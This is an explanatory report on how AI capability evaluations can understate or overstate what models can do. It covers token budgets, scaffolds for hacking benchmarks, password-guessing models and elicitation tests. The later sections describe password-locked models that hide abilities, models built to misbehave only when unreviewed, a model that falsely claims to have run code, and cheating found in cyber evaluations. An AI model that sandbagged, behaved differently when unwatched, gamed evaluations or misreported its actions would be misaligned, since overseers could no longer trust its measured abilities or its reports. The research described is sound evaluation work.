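A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses for software tasks. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

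$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$, the chance is 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8 and a success rate of roughly 30% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

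AISI measures models' hacking ability by their 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget affects them first. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Because AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, wasteful attempts alone cannot explain the pattern. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, though, and AISI could not include tasks that no model solved.

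Suppose a model can solve any hacking task but needs 1 million tokens for every hour an expert would take. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it would complete every task of up to two and a half hours and fail every longer one. To an evaluator, this cutoff would look like a limit to the model's ability, but it would come entirely from the budget. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens would let the same model complete tasks of up to 50 hours.

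For the best real models, the same twentyfold increase in token budget raised AISI's estimate of their horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The smaller rise suggests that the budget was not their only limit. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months.

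### How precise is the 14-hour estimate?

The July estimate of 14 hours is rough because it depends on extending a fitted curve past the tasks that AISI could test. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. In May, AISI wrote that without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons.

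The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's data has similar problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed that data in November and found that systematic errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such errors would matter less for a comparison between budgets. If all of AISI's human times were twice as long as they should be, the correct horizons would be 1 and 7 hours instead of 2 and 14, but the larger budget would still multiply the horizon by seven.

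How much progress a sevenfold increase represents depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's software tasks become only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI's increase from 2 to 14 hours is above that range, so it represents a substantial gain if hacking tasks follow the same pattern.

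Some of the successes may also come from cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a larger budget gives a model more time to find a shortcut around the intended task, the model's score can rise without any improvement in hacking ability.

### Weaker gains in some software tasks

METR's results are the main evidence that larger token budgets don't always help. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, partly because the model's setup used more tokens per action. The model used the budget productively, but the gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest. METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to benefit from a larger budget.

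Most of METR's tasks were too short to need very large budgets, which may explain part of the difference. But AISI's longest hacking task takes only 12 hours, yet some of its tasks required more than 10 million tokens, so task length cannot explain all of it. AISI suggests that models gain most when they can test their work and recover from mistakes. That may be easier in hacking, though it is also possible in much of software engineering.

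Very long software projects seem to need large token budgets. The MirrorCode test has models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not. The work would have taken an engineer weeks.

METR extended its own tests in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If AISI is right about why extra tokens help, they may help less with work like this, where a model cannot reliably test whether its idea is good.

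Doubling the token budget can greatly increase a model's measured success rate. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an AI agent succeeded in only 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, because it often used up the whole budget before writing anything. With 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs. The larger budget also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen, because fewer runs ended without producing anything.

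In four further runs, the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens, but the agent could use 230,000, and it succeeded in all four. This suggests that the extra tokens, rather than the stated limit, made the difference, though four runs are too few to be sure. A warning near the end can also help. METR saw some models' scores jump late in an attempt, after a reminder to submit their work before the tokens ran out. Cutting off a long attempt after 2.5 million tokens, as a curve like McFadyen and colleagues' does, may therefore understate what the model would have achieved if told about that limit.

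Readers often cannot tell how much a published score depends on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including developers' announcements, research papers and public rankings, that reported results or rules for the seven tests. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not state how many answers a model could submit.

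## How much do prompts, tools and training change what a model can be shown to do?

A better set-up can raise a model's score from near zero to perfect. In April 2024, Meta reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on a set of hacking tests. Two months later, two Google researchers gave the same model tools, room to reason and repeated attempts, and it scored 1.00. Most of the gain came from the set-up rather than the extra attempts. Such large underestimates may now be less common because developers train newer models to reason and use tools with little help, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

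### Google's rerun of Meta's hacking tests

Meta's benchmark *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) includes tests of whether a model can exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill past the memory reserved for it. Each task asks for an input that makes a small program print a score it could not normally produce. Meta showed the model the program's source code and required an answer with no reasoning. The scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt this area of cybersecurity in their present state.

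Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran the tests with Naptime, a scaffold modelled on how human security researchers work. The model could write out its reasoning, look through the code, run Python scripts and watch the program run in a debugger. When the model reported success, the scaffold checked the result. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
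|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

If one try counts as the same budget under both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo's configuration error was at least 0.69 and its budget error about 0.29. The budgets were not equal, because a Naptime attempt involves much more text than a bare answer. But even 20 bare answers, which are more responses than the 16 steps of a single Naptime attempt, raised the score only to 0.20.

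Many more attempts with Meta's prompt would probably not have closed the gap. Every success in those runs earned only partial credit of 0.5, which a model could get if its answer happened to be roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected the score to level off at around 0.50. John the Ripper's default rules similarly ran out of guesses in the 2015 password study.

Anthropic once planned to allow for weak elicitation by counting a task as passed if a model solved it at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that someone could probably make an occasional success reliable. This approach can fail when weak elicitation produces almost no successes. With Meta's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.02 in 20 tries, but it scored 0.99 with Naptime.

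Meta's set-up also hid a large difference between models. Over 20 tries, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same with Meta's prompt, but with Naptime GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggled to combine several tools in one attempt.

The smaller models were also held back by a missing explanation. Neither Meta's prompt nor Glazunov and Brand's mentioned that the task involved exploiting a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Even the improved evaluation had therefore understated that model's ability.

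The results are less clear on a second set of tests, in which the model has to crash a program. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand had also changed the test. They added software that detects memory errors more consistently, which by itself doubled the model's single-try score to 0.32. They then found and removed an unintended, much easier way to crash some of the programs. After that, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in 20 tries with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt. On a single try, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it. When a second team reports a higher score, some of the increase may come from looser scoring or a shortcut in the test.

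According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta responded by listing the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation in the next version of its benchmark, but kept the same method. Meta's low scores were poor evidence that the models posed little danger, though that conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such systems needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers.

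Glazunov and Brand also called for harder and more realistic tests. *ExploitGym*, a later benchmark of this kind, has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel. In each task, a model receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and must turn that input into a working attack. Leading models now succeed on a meaningful fraction of the tasks, but most remain difficult.

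### A disputed score on AI research tasks

RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks designed by METR. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported that the model scored 0.24 on a modified version of four of the tasks.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of developers' safety testing, compares this with results for the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the same four tasks, Anthropic measured that model at 0.21 and METR measured it at 0.51. Anthropic described the gap between the two models as within the noise, but the gap between the two evaluators was ten times as large.

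It is unclear how much of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Claude was configuration error. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. METR may also have allowed more attempts. For its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR used a "best-of-k" scaffold, which makes several attempts and keeps the best. If METR did the same with Claude, some of the gap was budget error. The critique's author assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but had acknowledged in an earlier post that they had not investigated how METR reported its results.

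Counting several attempts can greatly raise a model's score. The same critique reports that Google DeepMind first scored one of its models at about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

Anthropic had put some effort into elicitation. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet tools, revised the prompts after studying failures, and tried adding external memory. For its cyber tests, it also used a version of the model without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not lower the score.

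In one run on a different test, the result depended on the scoring rule. The task was to make a training program more efficient, and an expert's solution made it about four times faster. Claude made it more than seven times faster, then broke its working version and finished with a slower program than it had started with. Anthropic plotted the highest speed reached in each run, so it recorded a success. An evaluator who scored only the final program would have recorded a failure, unless the scaffold had saved the best version.

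### Outdated models and missing settings in academic papers

Researchers can also understate what AI can do by testing an old model and presenting the result as a finding about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available ones, and how often the papers leave out the settings needed to interpret a score.

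The researchers searched a database of academic papers for work on language models published from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 and found 112,303 records. Of these, 18,574 tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to extract details from each title and abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in full.

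To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{score of the best model available at the time} - \text{score of the best model the paper tested}$$

The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, papers still relied on GPT-4o more often than any other model.

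The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers reported when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year would cut the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay would raise it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Most papers therefore tested models that were behind the best available, but the gap may be much smaller than the headline figure.

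The missing settings are a more direct problem for anyone judging elicitation. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models reported whether this feature was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools reported whether the model had any. 1.2% reported every relevant setting, although the share reached 3% among papers from 2026. An evaluator who leaves out these details may still have chosen good settings, but readers cannot check. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

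Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI's abilities had tested more outdated models than other papers. The models in those papers were slightly closer to the best available, though the difference was not statistically significant. The audit therefore gives no reason to dismiss negative findings as a group. They did not rerun any tests, so the audit cannot show which findings would change with a newer model or a better set-up.

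Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several modest shortfalls can add up. If each of nine weaknesses in a set-up preserves 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the model retains only

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

or 39% of its full performance. In their example, a score of 80.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified falls to 9.9% after nine downgrades.

That example does not measure configuration error, because several of the downgrades also replace the model with an older one, and six of the nine effects are estimates based on related tests. Multiplying the effects also assumes that each one stays the same whatever the rest of the set-up, but Naptime's tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

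### Language models as password guessers

Some researchers have tested whether language models can guess passwords, so they face both measurement problems. If a model guesses few passwords, that may be poor evidence of either how strong the passwords are or what language models can do.

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, created 20,000 fictional user profiles with details such as names, birth dates and hobbies. They asked three small language models to suggest ten likely passwords for each person, without first training the models on passwords. TinyLlama did best, guessing 1.34% of the passwords when the researchers ignored capital letters and symbols. None of the models guessed any password exactly. Five traditional methods guessed between 17% and 31% in the study's main results, though the text gives a higher figure for one of them.

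The study's title is about why language models in general struggle with password cracking, but its results cover only three models. The researchers describe these as state-of-the-art open models, but the larger ones had only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the best models of 2025.

The set-up may also have lowered these three models' scores. The researchers limited each reply to between 50 and 80 tokens. For a numbered list of ten passwords, that leaves five to eight tokens per entry, including the number, so some lists may have been cut short. One of the models, Flan-T5-Small, scored 0.57% whether the researchers counted its first guess, its first five or all ten. That could happen if it rarely produced more than one usable guess.

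The comparison also does not show how any of the methods would perform against real users, because the profiles were fictional and a program generated their passwords. A traditional method could do well by matching that program.

*PassGPT+* trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters (about a tenth as many as TinyLlama), to guess passwords. Training on 9.5 million leaked RockYou passwords took 30 hours on a single consumer graphics card. With 100 million guesses, the model found 22.53% of a separate set of RockYou passwords. Without further training, it found about 18% of a sample from a 2020 leak.

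| | Rehman and colleagues | *PassGPT+* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | About 1.1 billion parameters | 117 million parameters |
| Training on passwords | None | 9.5 million leaked passwords |
| Target | Fictional people with known personal details | Leaked passwords with no personal details |
| Guesses | 10 for each person | 100 million for the whole set |
| Best result | 1.34% | 22.53% |

These two percentages are not comparable, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of training. The RockYou test set contains 2.4 million different passwords, each counted once, so ten correct guesses would find only 0.0004% of them. After 10,000 guesses, the trained model had found less than 0.01%. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the model was useless.

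The trained model shows that a small language model can guess passwords well. Rehman and colleagues had noted that their models lacked such training and that it might help. Their results are a lower bound on what three small models can do, tested with one prompt and a tight limit on output. They cannot support a conclusion about language models in general, especially if the concern is a criminal with leaked passwords and a graphics card.

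Even after training, a small mistake in the set-up could have hidden the model's ability and made the training seem to have failed. People usually start GPT-2's output with a marker for the beginning of a text, but the passwords used in training had no such marker. Given the marker, the trained model tended to produce fragments of words instead of passwords. The model's developers solved this by starting each guess with a random character.

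Training on passwords is not always enough, though. The same developers also trained PassDiffusion on passwords. It starts with a blank password and fills in the characters over many steps. After 10 million guesses, it had found only 0.03% of the test set, compared with 5.66% for PassGPT+. PassDiffusion was also a much smaller model, so the different method may not be the only reason it did worse.

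It is less clear whether GPT-2's knowledge of ordinary language helped. PassGPT, an earlier model trained only on passwords, found 19.37% with 100 million guesses. But PassGPT+ was also larger and went through its training data three times instead of once, and either change could explain some of the improvement. In the tests by Corrias and colleagues, the 2016 neural network comfortably beat PassGPT, so a newer type of language model does not automatically guess passwords better.

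### Has reinforcement learning closed the gap?

Some AI researchers think under-elicitation has become a smaller problem, at least for tasks that a computer can grade. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many such tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Models learn to reason at length, use tools and correct their own mistakes. In 2024, Naptime had to supply much of this from outside the model. If a model has already learned these skills in training, an evaluator who uses a simple scaffold should underestimate its abilities by less.

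On this view, performance on gradable tasks can also help set an upper limit on hidden ability on other tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of day-long coding tasks but 30% of day-long research tasks that require human judgment. An evaluator could cautiously assume that better elicitation might raise the research score to 80%. That assumption is cautious only if the coding score is close to the model's ceiling, the research tasks are no easier for the model than the coding tasks, and the model isn't deliberately hiding its abilities.

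Some recent results fit the view that set-ups now matter less. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR moved its tests to new evaluation software and added tasks. Its new estimates of models' abilities generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Larger changes would have been likely if the results had depended heavily on details of the old software. However, the effects of the new software and the new tasks could have offset each other. METR also produced both versions, so it might have missed the same techniques twice.

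Scores on RE-Bench have also risen so far that better elicitation could add little. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97%, so a better set-up could add at most three percentage points. These are pass rates, so they are not comparable with the disputed scores of 0.21 and 0.51. But once a model passes nearly all of a test, evaluators can no longer use that test to detect elicitation problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 45% of the time, which does not by itself show how much a better scaffold would have helped.

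In AISI's hacking tests, where a computer can check success, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Reinforcement learning may have contributed by teaching models to make good use of long attempts. Configuration error could therefore shrink while budget error grows, leaving the total shortfall as large as before.

Withholding reasoning and tools also lowers a model's score more if the model was trained to use them. Over 20 tries on the buffer overflow tests, switching to Naptime added 0.80 to GPT-4 Turbo's score but only 0.02 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use the tools well. Similarly, an evaluator who turns off a new model's reasoning could miss more of its ability than one who tests an older model that never had the feature. The optimistic view therefore applies mainly to evaluators who use the settings the developer trained the model for.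 Gringras and Salahshoor's audit suggests that readers usually cannot tell whether academic researchers did so.

Evaluators also have to consider how many people will try to get more out of a model after its release. METR (2024) warned that evaluators might not be able to rule out further gains from clever prompts and tools, especially for a widely used model. Reinforcement learning may make such gains rarer but not impossible.

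A direct test would give several generations of models both a basic scaffold and a carefully developed one, with the same token budget. If reinforcement learning has closed much of the gap, the difference between the two scores should shrink with each generation on tasks that a computer can grade. Researchers would need to include tasks that are still difficult for the newest models, because the difference would disappear on easy ones anyway. They would also need tasks that require human judgment to grade, where reinforcement learning has had less feedback to train on and evaluators may still be missing much of what models can do.

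## Can an elicitation method be checked when the model's ceiling is unknown?

Evaluators can check an elicitation method by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then measuring how much of that ability the method recovers. In such tests, fine-tuning on a few good examples usually recovers most of it, while prompting and reinforcement learning are less dependable. The implications for ordinary models are much less clear, because nobody knows those models' full ability or can bound it from a sample the way password researchers can bound their ceiling.

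### Models with a locked ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach. A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a trigger phrase and badly otherwise. This phrase is called the "password", but it has nothing to do with user accounts.

To lock a coding ability, the researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on solutions by GPT-4. They then trained a much weaker model to imitate the fine-tuned model, which gave them poor answers that still looked like attempts at the task. Finally, they trained the original coding model to give the strong answers when the trigger phrase was present and the poor ones otherwise.

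The score with the phrase tells the researchers how much ability is there to find. Let $s_0$ be the model's score without the phrase, $s_1$ its score with the phrase, and $s_e$ its score without the phrase after elicitation. The share of the hidden ability that the method recovers is

$$\frac{s_e - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

If a model solves 10% of problems without the phrase that unlocks it, 50% with the phrase, and 40% after elicitation without the phrase, the method has recovered 75% of the gap. The score with the phrase may not be the model's ceiling, because tools or further training might raise it.

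Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Demonstrations in one locked area also tended to unlock others. When the researchers locked a model on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one restored performance on the other, even if each had its own trigger phrase. Demonstrations from an area they had never locked did not help much.

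When the researchers instead used poor demonstrations, taken from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its score with the phrase, however many demonstrations they used. An evaluator who did not know about the phrase would have seen performance level off and might have taken that level for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had evaluated Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, so those results may have been too low for the same reason.

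Even good demonstrations fell short on one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code. The researchers had trained the strong version of this ability with reinforcement learning, and it outperformed anything the model learned by imitating reference answers. Imitation can therefore miss ability when a model's best way of doing a task differs from the demonstrator's.

Evaluators often lack good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is right. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several forms of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model at first rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen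 success that already happens sometimes, so it is least reliable when an ability is well hidden.

### A lock that resists prompting

The result of such a test depends on the lock as well as the elicitation method. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking their models, and they warned that the models were a poor choice for testing prompts.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore built a second kind of model, whose hidden ability was harder to unlock. They adapted circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts the internal patterns a model would use to produce unwanted output. These models also revealed the ability when given a password. They compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs.

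On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both standard password-locked and circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who had checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

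### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

If an ordinary model improves after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters because an attacker with little data or computing power could exploit an existing ability but might not be able to teach a new one.

One approach is to limit how much of the model the training can change. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. Such a small change can't store much new skill, which suggests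 that the model already had most of the ability.

The top of the gap in these percentages is the score after full fine-tuning, and nobody knows how far that score is from the model's ceiling. A method could recover 95% of the gap and still miss much of what the model can do, so these percentages do not mean the same thing as recovery in a locked model.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% when it learned from written solutions. An evaluator who used only written solutions could have concluded that the model largely lacked an ability that was easy to bring out.

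Some of the gain may have come from the model learning how to present its answers when the 13 parameters were trained, rather than from better mathematics. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the same model on the same problems before any training, taken from another team's set-up, so the set-up alone may account for a difference of 12 points.

### Counting the bits a model learns

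Another approach measures how much information the model takes from its training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for this based on the model's loss on each correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and 1/16 gives 4 bits.

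Suppose the model trains on $n$ examples, one after another. Let $\ell_i$ be its loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ its average loss on new examples once training is over. The excess description length (EDL) is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

The sum is the total surprise during training, and $nL_{\text{test}}$ is the surprise expected if the finished model were tested on $n$ new examples. The difference, EDL, measures what the model learned that carries over to new cases. Memorised answers don't count, because they don't reduce the loss on new examples. If the training answers are random, EDL is about zero, however long the training lasts.

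Two hypothetical models take a test in which every question has 16 possible answers. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 4 bits. Model A already knows the subject but has misunderstood the questions. One example corrects this, and its loss falls to 1 bit and stays there. Model B has to learn the subject, so its losses on the four training examples are 4, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and its loss on new questions afterwards is 1 bit.

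After four examples, the two models perform equally well. Model A's EDL is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) − 4 × 1 = 3 bits, and Model B's is (4 + 4 + 3 + 2) − 4 × 1 = 9 bits. The next table shows the result of stopping earlier, assuming that a model's loss on new questions always equals its loss on the next example.

| Training examples | Model A: EDL | Model A: EDL per example | Model B: EDL | Model B: EDL per example |
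|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 9 | 2.25 |

EDL per example falls for Model A because further examples add no new information. It rises for Model B because each example helps the model learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues propose the fall as a sign of eliciting and the rise as a sign of teaching.

Experiments support the idea. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. The pattern held across several model families and across tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. In another experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. Learning a later task that used the skill then looked like elicitation and took about 10 to 100 times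 less information. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers had added the earlier knowledge themselves.

The patterns can still mislead. A model that lacks an ability may quickly learn the expected answer format, so its EDL per example falls at first, as it would if the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself to reduce this effect. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and the theory so far covers only learning from examples, not reinforcement learning.

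EDL also does not reveal the ceiling. It can suggest that an improvement came from an existing ability, but it cannot detect an ability that the training fails to bring out. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether the trend in EDL could predict the best performance a model might reach.

### From built models to ordinary ones

Nobody knows whether artificial hiding is generally easier or harder to undo than natural underperformance. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be easier. Their models follow a simple rule based on the trigger phrase, whereas an ordinary model's performance may depend on its prompt in much more complicated ways. They had also trained the models to give strong answers whenever the phrase appeared, which may have made those answers unusually easy to elicit without the phrase. Finally, the poor answers were imitations of good ones,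 which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

They tested part of this concern with models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the functions first and acquired the lock later, as in the main experiments. Others had the lock from the start of training and needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That was still few examples overall, but these were toy models with 18 million parameters.

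Other ordinary failures may be easier to fix than a lock. Google's researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's hacking tests by giving it tools and room to reason, not by overcoming any resistance. Locked models cannot be used to test for this kind of failure, because they hide only abilities that a prompt could bring out. An evaluator whose method unlocks every such model could still miss a large gain from a better scaffold.

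Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for a more realistic test using publicly available models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate facts about certain topics. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had evidently learned at least some of the facts. The researchers had another AI model generate questions and chose 90 that one of the tested models had tended to answer inaccurately. They then compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of a model without such training.

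One model gave 26% of the facts when asked each question ten times. After fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%, again in ten tries per question. The training data contained none of the facts, so the fine-tuning must have elicited them rather than taught them. The number of tries was the same, so the gain came from a better configuration.

In earlier studies, researchers got built models to reveal secrets by having them continue the user's side of the conversation. On the models tested here, which had learned to withhold information during ordinary development, the same technique produced less honest answers than asking directly. Success on a built model therefore does not guarantee success on a model of this kind. Several other techniques worked on both kinds of model, including showing the model a series of earlier questions with truthful answers, which also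 worked on much larger models.

Researchers know less about a model's ceiling when the hidden ability is more realistic. In this more natural test, the model that gave 73% of the facts may never have known the other 27%, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring them out. With a password-locked model, the researchers could have checked by using the password.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to extend a method from purpose-built models to ordinary ones. They studied unwanted behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, rather than ability. They built five models that each misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five controls that never misbehaved. They could not distinguish the two groups using ten kinds of prompting attack.

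The researchers then trained every model on open examples of the bad behaviour, but updated only 5% of the parameters. The models with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than the controls. This difference disappeared when the researchers updated too few parameters for any model to learn, or so many that the controls caught up.

They then tested an ordinary Qwen model that occasionally claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search through large numbers of prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompt that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the model learned to fake running code 64% as strongly as it did with full training. It did not learn the other two behaviours at all.

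The match with the earlier search is encouraging, but it does not prove that the method finds everything, because that search could have missed behaviours too. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. In one comparison, the method failed to identify the model they had built to leave tasks unfinished. It also requires examples of the behaviour, so an evaluator must already suspect it.

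Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a theoretical reason to expect results to carry over from one cause of underperformance to another. Training should remove a habit that makes a model underperform, whatever its cause, if it penalises every instance of that habit. Tests on models that underperform for many different reasons would support this better than repeated tests on models with one kind of lock.

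The argument depends on the training penalising the habit. Training on human demonstrations may not penalise it if people do not use the model's best strategy. On METR's research engineering tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better.

### Human attackers and the model's own behaviour

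Redwood Research draws a distinction similar to Barnett and Thiergart's, between elicitation that bounds what human adversaries could get from a model and elicitation that bounds what the model might do on new inputs in deployment.

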